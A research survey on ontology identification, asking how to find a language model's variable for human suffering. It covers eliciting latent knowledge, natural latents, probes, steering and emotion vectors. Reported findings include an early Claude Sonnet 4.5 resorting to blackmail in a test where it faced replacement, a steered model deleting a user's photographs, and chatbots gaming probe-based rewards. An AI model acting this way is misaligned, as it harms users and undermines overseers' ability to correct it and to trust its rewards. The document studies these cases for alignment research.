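To read human pain from a model's internal state, we have to assume that the model has a variable for pain. But a model's ontology, the set of concepts and variables it uses to represent the world, may differ from ours. It might contain nothing that corresponds to suffering, or several variables that fit the word about equally well. Alignment researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding which parts of a model's ontology correspond to a given human concept.

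### When an agent's model of the world changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early statement of the problem. Suppose an agent that believes in classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and the goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms. The agent would then face an ontological crisis, in which its old goal no longer determines which states are good.

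An agent can avoid such crises if its goal refers only to its own sensor readings, because any model it adopts must still predict those readings. For example, a carer rewarded for calm-looking images would never face such a crisis. But de Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the readings.

The paper's own method is to translate the goal. If $U_0$ gives the value of each state in the old model, the value of a state $s$ in the new model is

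$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

where $\phi$ spreads each new state over the old states that it most resembles. To find $\phi$, the method looks for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other. Translating a state, predicting the result of an action and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as staying in one model, and both models should predict similar sensor readings.

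de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

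That goal was easy to translate because the agent can detect when it has reached the end. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the same translation would give the second position a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5, even though standing in the third position doesn't half achieve anything the designers wanted. Suffering is more like a middle position than an end, because no sensor reading clearly identifies it. The method is also impractical for large models, and the paper offers it mainly to encourage others to work on the problem.

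Yudkowsky later posed a version of the problem with a deliberately simple goal. The task is to design an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond has a good enough definition in chemistry, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, so nobody has to settle what people value. But an agent that learns its own physics may not represent carbon atoms, and its programmers would have to specify in advance how to recognise carbon in a theory they have never seen.

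### ARC's version of the problem

Christiano and colleagues treat ontology identification as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, in which the predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one. The main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They were unsure whether this case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

Sometimes the correspondence is simple. A person may think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the predictor records what is at every point in space. A translator can search those points for the diamond and check which description fits.

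Other mismatches are harder. The predictor might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, a picture Christiano and colleagues find useful but don't expect to be common. Or it might use abstractions that people lack, such as unfamiliar principles of sociology that predict how a society will develop without representing any individual's preferences or beliefs. A hospital's predictor might forecast complaints, call-bell use and next month's morphine orders from staffing levels and diagnoses, with no variable for how any one patient feels. With enough work, one could derive predictions about individuals from such a model. But predicting what a nurse would say might be easier for a reporter attached to it than reconstructing one patient's pain.

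They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours and may not look like concepts at all. They note that researchers already recognise some structures in large language models but not many others.

People could learn the predictor's model themselves, with AI help, and then use it to label cases. But the model that predicts best may drop familiar concepts like "diamond", which would leave people unable to label anything except the observations. Christiano and colleagues still see some hope in studying such a model directly. They compare it to receiving the code that runs our universe. Once someone found the true correspondence between the code and everyday life, it might be obviously right. That seems plausible for diamonds, but two researchers could find the people in the code, and then their neurons, and still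 disagree about which neural activity was suffering.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that human values in general raise this difficulty, which he called the pointers problem. People mostly care about latent variables in their own models of the world, rather than their observations themselves or the exact arrangement of atoms. For example, a woman who wants her father to be free of pain wants this even on days when she can't visit, and false reassurances over the phone don't satisfy that wish.

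Write $Z$ for the variables in her model and $W$ for those in the carer's. Her preferences have the form $U(Z)$, but the carer can only plan with its own variables, so it needs a translation $f$ and will maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(f(W))\big]$$

If both models predict every observation equally well, comparing their predictions does not determine $f$. There may also be no correct $f$. For example, she may want her grandmother's ghost to be at peace, but an accurate model of the world has no variable for the ghost's state of mind. Whether suffering is more like the father's pain or the ghost's peace is partly a philosophical question, but the practical difficulty remains even if suffering is real.

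### Three variables that agree on ordinary patients

Suppose the carer's predictor has three variables that could each be interpreted as suffering. The first tracks signals of bodily damage in the nerves and blood, the second tracks how unpleasant the person feels, and the third tracks how much suffering an observer would infer from the video. The observer does not know when someone is acting or anaesthetised. The table simplifies each variable to 1 (high) or 0 (low).

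| Case | Damage signals | Felt unpleasantness | Observer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groans with a fresh wound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has healed and is reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoic with a fresh wound | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actor playing a wounded soldier | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anaesthetised, but pulls a leg away when cut | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Runner in the last mile of a marathon | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are ordinary patients. Suppose developers fit an estimator that is a weighted combination of the three variables:

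$$s = w_D D + w_U U + w_J J, \qquad w_D + w_U + w_J = 1$$

On ordinary patients, $D$, $U$ and $J$ are equal, so every choice of weights gives the correct answer, and adding more ordinary patients, however many, would not narrow the choice.

The unusual cases distinguish the three candidates. If someone correctly labels the stoic as suffering, then $w_D + w_U = 1$, so $w_J = 0$ and the observer's judgement gets no weight. Correctly labelling the actor also gives $w_J = 0$, so it adds nothing. Labelling the anaesthetised patient as not suffering gives $w_D + w_J = 0$, which together with the stoic's label leaves $w_U = 1$. Two well-chosen cases are therefore enough to pick felt unpleasantness out of these three candidates. With $n$ candidates that vary independently, developers would need $n-1$ such cases, and a large network may contain a great many candidates.

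Correct labels are also hard to get. A nurse who judges by appearances would label the stoic as comfortable, which gives $w_J = 1$ and selects the wrong variable. The stoic might admit to the pain later. The anaesthetised patient can report on waking that they felt nothing, but some anaesthetic drugs prevent memories from forming, so the patient might only be reporting that they remember nothing.

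The runner's row is identical to the stoic's, yet many people would say that the stoic is suffering and the runner, who chose to run and is glad of it, is not. If they are right, no rule based on these three variables can get both cases right, and the estimator needs a fourth variable for what the pain means to the person.

### Penalties on the reporter

If labels can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, developers could try to make training prefer the translator for other reasons. Instead of the error $L(r)$ alone, training would minimise

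$$L(r) + \lambda\, C(r)$$

where $C(r)$ penalises some feature of the reporter $r$ that simulators tend to have. When both reporters fit the labels perfectly, the penalty decides between them. Christiano and colleagues try several penalties and construct a counterexample to each.

A penalty on complexity should favour a translator over a human simulator, especially if the translator answers only one kind of question. The simulator has to contain a person's whole way of understanding the world, whereas the translator only has to specify how particular human concepts appear in the predictor. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. If the predictor represents a patient as molecules, a translator for "Is this patient suffering?" must specify which molecular processes in a brain amount to suffering. Nobody knows how long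 that specification would be, and a rule for what a nurse would conclude from a video could easily be shorter.

The translator can take less computation time than the simulator, because it looks up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to work out what a person would infer. This advantage disappears if the human inference is easy. A nurse takes a few seconds to judge a face, and imitating that may take less computation than consulting a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful here, because they can't rule out a clever training set on which simulating a human would always take more computation. For pain, the set might consist of cases where a patient's condition becomes clear only after comparing weeks of records, though someone would still have to label them correctly.

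**Reliance on downstream variables.** The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that needs the video is suspect. An honest reporter can answer from variables computed earlier, such as the patient's pain itself. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it uses. This can fail because what people will believe may be settled before the truth is. Suppose the carer gives a long-acting muscle relaxant an hour before changing a dressing. After the injection, it is certain that nobody will see any sign of pain, but the dressing change may or may not hurt. A reporter that answers "comfortable" as soon as it can show either that the patient will be comfortable or that everyone will think so can answer at that point. It uses less of the predictor's computation than an honest reporter, so it is penalised less, but its answer is wrong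 if the dressing change hurts.

Developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor and produces nonsense if someone rearranges that predictor's variables, whereas a simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and answering nonsensically when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as even an enormous predictor can be. For example, a predictor might apply a few laws of physics to every atom in the ward.

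Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising inconsistent answers across cases. Suppose two patients have the same wound and almost identical records, but only one has had the relaxant. A simulator would report pain in one and comfort in the other, which should look inconsistent. However, a reporter could learn to give false answers that pass whatever consistency checks people apply. They think this counterexample is far from conclusive, and that some check might make honesty the easiest way to pass.

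These penalties are meant to exclude the human simulator, which in the table is the observer's judgement. Excluding it is enough in the diamond case, where the remaining candidate is the diamond's location. In the suffering case, it leaves both damage signals and felt unpleasantness, and some of the penalties probably favour the damage signals. Damage comes before feeling causally, so a predictor that roughly simulates events in order will compute it first. Damage signals are probably also simpler to locate, since researchers know much more about how nerves respond to injury than about how a brain produces unpleasantness. A penalty that solved the diamond problem could therefore produce a carer that treats the anaesthetised patient's leg and ignores grief.

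### Concepts that different models share

The hopeful reply is the idea of natural abstractions, which holds that minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) lists some evidence for it. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which they could not do without already having most of the right concepts. Researchers find human-interpretable structure in neural networks, and separately trained networks seem to converge on similar internal representations.

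Their own contribution is a theorem about when translation is guaranteed. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem concerns two properties of a latent variable $\Lambda$. It *mediates* if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. It is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to determine it:

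$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Temperature is an example, because it can be measured from any sizeable portion of a gas in equilibrium, and two portions far apart have nothing else in common.

When each agent's latent variable mediates, the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whichever variable the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent's variable is natural. Everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to pass through the second agent's variable, and a redundant variable is something they share, so the second agent's variable must determine it. Conversely, the second agent might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent variable, since both mediate trivially. To be translatable in either case, the first agent's variable must be computable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone.

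The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation is exact and each part leaves at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the variable, the other agent's variable leaves at most $2\varepsilon$. In the earlier patient example, pain has a probability of 0.6 and the face is misleading one time in ten. Let $X_1$ be the face and $X_2$ an equally informative groan. The uncertainty about pain is 0.97 bits before any observation and 0.46 bits after either seeing the face or hearing the groan. By the theorem, another model's latent variable leaves at most 0.92 bits, which is hardly better than no guarantee.

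Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations, which helps a lot if the observations are independent. With five independent looks at the face in the morning and five in the afternoon, each group leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about a lasting pain, and the bound falls to 0.08.

But observations of the same face aren't independent given the pain, because a stoic who hides pain in the morning will hide it in the afternoon too. The morning and afternoon observations share information about how much distress the person *shows*. Shown distress is close to a natural latent because either observation reveals it, while felt pain is not, because neither does. For these observations, the theorem guarantees a translation of shown distress but not of felt pain. A better choice of observations might reverse this, such as a private conversation and the response to a test dose of painkiller,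 if both reliably revealed the pain.

The theorem has other limits, some of which the paper states. Natural latents don't always exist, and the agents still face the hard problem of matching words to latents. The theorem guarantees that one variable is a function of another but doesn't limit how complicated the function is, so ARC's complexity counterexample still applies. For concepts that satisfy the conditions, though, the theorem rules out the worst case, in which a good predictor lacks the information.

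### When a linear translation is enough

A more practical line of work starts from the feedback people give. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person values a course of events $\xi$ by adding up its features:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega$$

where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present and $R_\omega$ is how much the person likes it. The person may misjudge what happened, so their feedback on an observation $o$ uses believed strengths instead:

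$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

If developers know what the person believes about each observation, they can sometimes infer $R$ from the person's feedback. In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes that a flaw is present, the ratings are compatible with any attitude to flaws, and a system trained on them might be rewarded for writing insecure code. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the other flaw.

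The same calculation works for the carer. Suppose a nurse rates a patient who is visibly in pain $-1$ and a comfortable patient 0. The nurse also rates a masked patient 0, believing that patient to be comfortable. Developers who know this belief is false can infer that the nurse assigns $-1$ to pain and correct the masked patient's rating to $-1$, but only because they already know the patient is in pain. The method recovers how much the nurse minds pain, but developers need another way to determine $\lambda$, the amount of pain there is.

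Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a large pretrained model. The model's features $\hat\lambda$ need not be the person's own. It is enough that some fixed linear map $\Psi$ turns the model's features into the person's, and also turns the model's version of the person's beliefs into those beliefs:

$$\Psi \circ \hat\lambda = \lambda, \qquad \Psi \circ \hat\epsilon = \epsilon$$

If such a map exists, the model can represent both what the person values and the feedback they give. If the feedback is also unambiguous within the model's richer set of features, developers can infer the correct values without writing down the person's concepts. Adding features makes such a map more likely to exist, but it can also increase the ambiguity, in which case developers need more varied feedback to remove it.

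Sparse autoencoders give some reason to expect linear maps to work. They represent a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. They are linear in the relevant sense, and they often find features that people can interpret. Lang and Forré describe their proposal as preliminary.

Suffering might not be linear in the available features. Suppose someone suffers if they feel something unpleasant that they have not chosen. With $U$ for unpleasantness and $C$ for choice, this is $U(1-C)$, and no weighted sum of $U$ and $C$ equals it in all four cases. To score 1 for unchosen pain and 0 for both chosen and unchosen comfort, the sum must give $U$ a weight of 1 and $C$ a weight of 0, so it also counts a runner's chosen pain as suffering. A linear translation exists only if the model already has a feature for the combination, such as "unpleasant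 and unwanted". A model that predicts people well may have one, because people act very differently when they can't stop what hurts them, but developers would have to check.

### Interpretations that only make the labels come out true

A reporter that never misreports the predictor's state can still fail if it attaches words to the wrong parts of that state. In logic, a set of sentences usually has many interpretations that make all of them true, including ones in which "diamond" refers to eggs. Labelled answers likewise usually fit many readings of the predictor. Training searches for any reading that makes those answers true, and the predictor gives no signal when the reading is wrong. In translation between two human languages, by contrast, people who speak both can correct the dictionary.

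How serious this is depends on whether the wrong readings match the labels by coincidence. A network with a million yes-or-no features has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs of features, and a reporter might answer by checking whether the two features in some pair are equal. If each pair had an independent 50% chance of matching each label, about 470 pairs would match all of 30 labels. With 50 labels, the expected number falls below one in a thousand. More data therefore eliminates coincidences quickly. It doesn't eliminate readings based on damage signals or an observer's judgement, because these agree with the labels on ordinary patients for a reason and will still agree after a million more such patients are added.

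One remedy is to check how the network works as well as whether its answers are right. Interpretability researchers could label what small parts of the predictor do, and developers could train the reporter on those labels. Researchers could also track when each concept first appears during training to help work out what it represents. This would help distinguish damage signals, which depend on injury, from a variable that also responds to bad news. This approach depends on interpretability research that is still incomplete, and the reporter would learn the researchers' systematic mistakes along with their methods.

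### Extending a concept from a finite set of examples

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could safely identify a concept from a finite set of ordinary examples. Suppose a method never answers "comfortable" for a patient who is suffering, and always settles at least one case that people could not label. Developers could add those cases to the training set and run the method again. If each run settled more cases, the method might eventually settle all of them.

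That would include cases where we would have to revise our concept of suffering, such as patients on morphine who still feel pain but no longer mind it. Someone who had only thought about ordinary pain would have to decide whether such a patient is suffering, and the decision would depend partly on why they cared about suffering. Labels for groaning and comfortable patients contain no obvious information about why we care. If the method gets the morphine case right anyway, it is unclear where the information came from.

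Critics reply that repetition can't create information. Whatever the method concludes in the last round was already implied by the first training set and the method's assumptions, so the argument shows at most that the two guarantees are too strong to both be true. Absolute safety is certainly an unrealistic requirement, but if each round were safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all of a hundred rounds would be safe with probability 0.37. The process might also add only trivial variations, such as the same patient under a different blanket, and never reach the morphine case.

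A more useful reply is that the method does not have to settle every case. It could label the patient on morphine "unclear", and developers could restrict the carer to plans that lead to clear cases. But recognising an unclear case already requires some understanding of the concept of suffering. The method has to identify, without examples, that changing a patient's brain chemistry might affect whether they are suffering while changing their blanket does not. There is no formal proof that this is possible or impossible. People do it reasonably well, which suggests that it is possible, though they draw on a lifetime of other knowledge.

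### What the word refers to

Christiano and colleagues hope that asking only about facts with clear answers will be enough. They argue that if it becomes unclear whether people are healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and that an AI that keeps the world out of such situations never has to resolve the ambiguity.

Another suggestion is to ask why things look as they do. People who look happy on camera might be moving pictures, actors trained to seem happy, or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. An AI that can tell these causes from the usual ones does not need a theory of happiness. A hospital could similarly ask whether a patient looks calm for the usual reasons. This would catch the muscle relaxant, but it might also flag a new painkiller that works by an unfamiliar mechanism. Someone would still have to know which drug reduces suffering in order to approve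 the painkiller and reject the relaxant.

Some philosophers think that suffering consists in how an experience feels, and that the feeling is a further fact beyond anything physical. They argue that a complete description of a person's nerves and behaviour seems to leave open whether the person feels anything. If this further fact has no effects of its own, representing it won't make a predictor more accurate, and no probe will find it. These philosophers can still accept that feelings reliably accompany certain brain states in humans. The carer's developers could then look for those states, but they would need people's reports to identify them.

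Functionalists think suffering is whatever state plays a certain role in a person's life, and they deny that there is any further fact. Injury or loss causes the state, it takes over the person's attention, and the person wants it to end. This view is the most encouraging for ontology identification, because a good predictor should represent a state that affects behaviour in so many ways. Opponents object that something could play the role without feeling like anything. The role is also vague in borderline cases. A barely conscious patient, for example, may have a state that plays only part of it.

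Illusionists agree that there is no further fact to find beyond the states and reactions involved in suffering, and they try to explain why there seems to be one. They think the brain represents some of its own states as having a special inner quality that those states lack. They don't deny that people are in agony or that it matters. Their critics think we are less likely to be wrong about the awfulness of pain than about anything else.

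People also disagree about what makes an experience unpleasant. It may be a distinctive feeling that all unpleasant experiences share, or it may be that the person wants the experience to stop. On the first view, the runner may feel plenty of unpleasantness. On the second, a runner who would refuse to have the pain taken away is hardly suffering, and neither is a patient on morphine who no longer minds the pain.

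"Suffering" may also be a rough name for several states that usually occur together. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people it works for blame bad air, or "miasma". If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, they think the AI should say that there was miasma, because something real lies behind the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should say that there was none. If "suffering" is a similarly rough term, its ordinary meaning may not settle whether the stoic, the grieving widow and the patient on morphine are suffering.

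For a carer with human patients, the dispute about a further fact probably matters less than the dispute about wanting. People who disagree about the further fact can still agree about which brain states to reduce in a patient who can speak. They are more likely to disagree about an anaesthetised patient, who can't report anything. But whether unpleasantness depends on what a person wants affects routine decisions, such as whether to interrupt a painful physiotherapy session that the patient asked for.

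Developers who can't settle these questions could still limit the damage from a wrong answer. Averaging several candidate variables would be a mistake, because the carer could raise its reward by lowering whichever was easiest to lower, and that would often be the observer's judgement. They could instead penalise the carer for the highest of the candidates:

$$R = -\max(D, U, J)$$

A carer with this reward gains nothing from masking a wounded patient's pain, since damage signals and felt unpleasantness stay high. It would not overlook the stoic, but it would offer morphine to the actor and try to stop the runner a mile from the finish.

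## Emotion variables inside language models and their use as rewards

Developers can penalise a carer for damage signals or felt unpleasantness only if they can find variables for them in a model. In 2026 several groups looked for such variables in language models and found some for emotions and pain. Another group trained a model on rewards computed from its internal variables, but the aim was factual accuracy, not welfare.

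### How probes and steering work

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an activation. It updates this list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. To train a probe for suffering, developers would run messages from people who are suffering and people who aren't through the model, save the activation $h$ from one layer, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $k$ so that

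$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+k)}}$$

is close to 1 for people who are suffering and close to 0 for everyone else. The probe never receives the message itself, only $h$. A simpler recipe subtracts one average from another:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{suffering}} - \bar h_{\text{not suffering}}$$

The vector $v$ is a direction in activation space, and the reading for a new message is how far its activation extends along $v$.

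Both recipes pick up anything that differs between the two sets of messages. Suppose the network has one direction, $a$, for "the writer is suffering" and another, $m$, for "the text mentions distress". If 90% of the suffering writers mention distress and 10% of the others do, the subtraction gives $v = a + 0.8\,m$. If $a$ and $m$ are at right angles and have length 1, a message that never mentions distress, but whose writer the model infers is suffering, adds 1 to the reading, while a contented novelist's request for help with a death scene adds 0.8. Researchers therefore choose comparison texts that match the target texts in as many incidental features as possible.

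A probe can read a variable that the rest of the network ignores. Steering tests for this. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running,

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v,$$

and check whether the output changes in the way the concept would predict. They compare the result with random vectors of the same length, because any large push disturbs a network. If only $v$ has the predicted effect, the later layers respond to that direction in particular. It can still be unclear whether the direction matters at the strengths it reaches without help.

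### When a variable represents a user's suffering

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The paper deals with beliefs about whether sentences are true, but developers could apply the same criteria to a variable that supposedly represents "this user is suffering".

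Readings are accurate if they are right when the model should know the answer and researchers know it too. Accuracy can therefore be tested only in clear cases, where many other properties accompany the one of interest. For example, uncontroversially true statements are usually also easy to verify online, and users who are clearly suffering are usually also those any reader would judge to be suffering.

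Coherence means that paraphrases get the same reading and negations get the opposite one. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested another team's truth probes, which were over 80% accurate on common facts. Accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A coherent suffering variable would fall when a user writes "the pain has finally stopped", even though the message contains the word "pain".

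For uniformity, the same method of reading the variable must work across subjects. If a probe trained on bereaved users fails on users with migraine, developers have little reason to trust it on users in debt.

A model uses the variable if the variable functions as a belief. If researchers steer the model to increase the variable for "this user is suffering", the model should predict that the user's next message will be one a suffering person would write, and a chatbot trained to be helpful should ask what is wrong. If the chatbot only writes gloomier prose, the steered direction probably controls the tone of the output.

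The four criteria don't rule out a human simulator. A variable for "a reader would think this user is suffering" could do well on all of them. It is right in the clear cases, it can be coherent and uniform, and it helps predict conversations because people respond to what they think others feel. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about truth, noting that "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

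### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, and told it not to use the word or its synonyms. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to get one vector per emotion. Finally, they removed from these vectors the directions that explained half of the variation in the model's activations on a set of neutral dialogues.

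The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. When a user writes about *not* feeling an emotion, its vector is active at the emotion word in early layers but close to zero by the late ones. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a user who reports taking Tylenol. As the stated dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active, even though only the number in the message changes.

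To test whether emotion vectors affect the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the ones whose ordinary activity best predicted the model's preferences also changed those preferences most when added. Adding vectors also changed the model's behaviour in a test where it plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns of an executive's affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it.

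This is good evidence that the model uses the vectors, but mostly to determine what its own character, the Assistant, will do. A welfare estimator needs an emotion variable for the user.

The model seems to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, whether the speaker is the human or the Assistant. The team wrote dialogues, choosing the human's and the Assistant's emotions independently, then extracted vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the human or the Assistant was speaking. The vectors for the other party's emotion also resembled each other, but they were almost at right angles to the current speaker's. The pattern was the same when the team replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The team found no separate set of variables for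 the user, though they can't rule one out.

An estimator would therefore have to switch vectors whenever the turn changes. Suppose developers forget this and reward a chatbot for a low average of present-speaker sadness over the whole conversation. If a user writes 100 tokens with an average reading of 0.8 and the chatbot replies with 300 cheerful tokens that each read zero, the average is 0.2. A cheerful reply of 700 tokens lowers it to 0.1, whether or not the user feels any better.

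Even the correct vector doesn't represent only the other person's feelings, since the other-speaker vectors also seem to include how the present speaker might react to them. During a user's own turn, a vector can also reflect the model's assessment of the situation. In another version of the Tylenol example, a user says they feel great because 8,000 milligrams took away all their pain. The "terrified" vector is more active on this message than on one that mentions 1,000 milligrams, though the user is evidently not terrified. A carer would want to know about the overdose, but a reward that treated this activation as the user's fear would misrepresent how the user feels.

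The emotion vectors mostly follow the text, encoding whichever emotion helps to predict what comes next, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. If a passage mentions a calm person, then an angry one, and later refers back to the calm person as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at that word.

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a variable that stays active whether or not the emotion is relevant at that moment. They created dialogues in which a preamble described a character's emotion and the character then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. A probe trained to distinguish 15 emotions was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the conversation was on a neutral topic. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated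 the probe most had little discernible emotional content, and the team suspects that the probe had learned quirks of the dialogues. They think that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model probably stores it nonlinearly or looks it up from earlier text when needed.

A chatbot can remember that a user is grieving by looking up earlier messages, but this complicates the reward. Suppose a user mentions a parent's death and then spends an hour asking about spreadsheets. A probe that reads only the latest tokens would record the change of subject as relief, and a chatbot rewarded for that reading would learn to change the subject. Developers could instead add a question about how the user is doing and then read the model's state, since the question might prompt the model to retrieve the earlier message.

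### The arrangement of emotions in other models

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, studied how two smaller open models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, arrange emotions relative to each other. They had the models name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the activations from correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. A map drawn from these distances resembled one psychologists use, whose axes are valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The arrangement was slightly curved, but straight lines approximated it well, which is encouraging for probes that read a single direction.

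Sofroniew and colleagues found the same two axes in Claude and weren't surprised, because they think a much simpler model of the emotion words might show them too. The axes show that a model has learned how emotions relate to one another, but not that it places a particular user correctly along them. Choi and Weber took their labels from outside raters who had read the comments, so they counted an answer as correct when the model agreed with those raters.

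### A direction for pain

Pain is closer to what a carer needs to estimate. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pain direction from 25 open models. They contrasted sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about fear, anger, things going badly, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events. The direction separated pain from these controls in every model. It also gave much lower readings for sentences about painless injuries, so it doesn't just detect injury.

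Tagliabue and colleagues studied a concept that is active inside a model, and the suffering users in their test conversations were fictional. The results are still a reason for caution about using a direction labelled "pain" to estimate how a user feels. The researchers measured activation along this direction just before the model's reply in 420 short conversations, on a scale where zero is the average conversation.

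| Conversation | Pain direction | Fear direction | Negative-emotion direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mistreats or threatens the model | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| User is suffering | −0.60 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Neutral conversations averaged −0.35 on the pain direction. Conversations with users in physical pain, for instance from a kidney stone, averaged −1.43, the lowest of all 21 types. A chatbot rewarded for a low reading would get more reward for talking to a user in physical pain than to one who criticises its work.

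The findings on Claude are consistent with the direction representing the current speaker's pain, since the model is about to speak at the point of measurement. The user's pain may lie along a different direction. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish the model's own pain from the current speaker's.

Ferrara (2026), in the November follow-up *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found that the answer also depends on the layer. Ferrara aimed each of 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker or the user, and rebuilt the pain direction at every layer of three models. Harm to the assistant gave the highest reading in some early and middle layers, most clearly in the largest model. Harm to other people usually gave the highest reading in the late layers. Developers who chose a layer by how well it separated sentences about pain could end up measuring either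 harm to the assistant or harm to other people.

The steering results show that a direction can strongly affect a model's behavior without playing the role of the state it is named after. Tagliabue and colleagues offered a fine-tuned model, Qwen 2.5 32B, a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. Without steering, it never deleted the photographs. It deleted them 83% of the time with the pain direction added, 10% with a sadness direction and 8% with random ones. People in pain normally try to make it stop, but the steered model was less likely than the unsteered one to press a button that offered relief with no drawback (56% against 86%). When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as its answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. The researchers conclude that steering disrupts the model's avoidance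 of harm, but they don't claim that it makes the model prefer harm.

The experiments also included 140 conversations in which users insulted, dismissed or misled the model, which activates the direction without steering. The model never chose to delete the photographs in 560 opportunities. That option was extreme, and milder ones might have given a different result, but these trials show that a direction's effect under strong steering can differ from its effect in ordinary conversation.

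Asking a model what state it is in may not be a reliable substitute for using a probe. Ferrara added the pain direction while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed. The 32B model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. A probe at the same point in the network could distinguish added pain from added sadness almost perfectly, and the model could too after training on examples. So a variable can be readable and affect behaviour without appearing in the model's own account. Ferrara knew the right answer in each trial because the experiment had added the pain.

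### What a user's words can reveal

All these tests gave the models text. A text-only model knows nothing about a particular user except what the conversation contains. If two people type "I'm fine, just tired" into otherwise identical conversations and only one of them is in despair, the activations are identical and every probe gives both the same reading. More generally, let $S$ be the user's suffering, $X$ the text and $Z$ any variable the model computes from it. Then

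$$I(S; Z) \le I(S; X)$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Training on billions of other people's words can help a model interpret $X$, but it can't add information about this user. If 30% of the people who write that message in that situation are in despair, the best possible estimate is 0.3.

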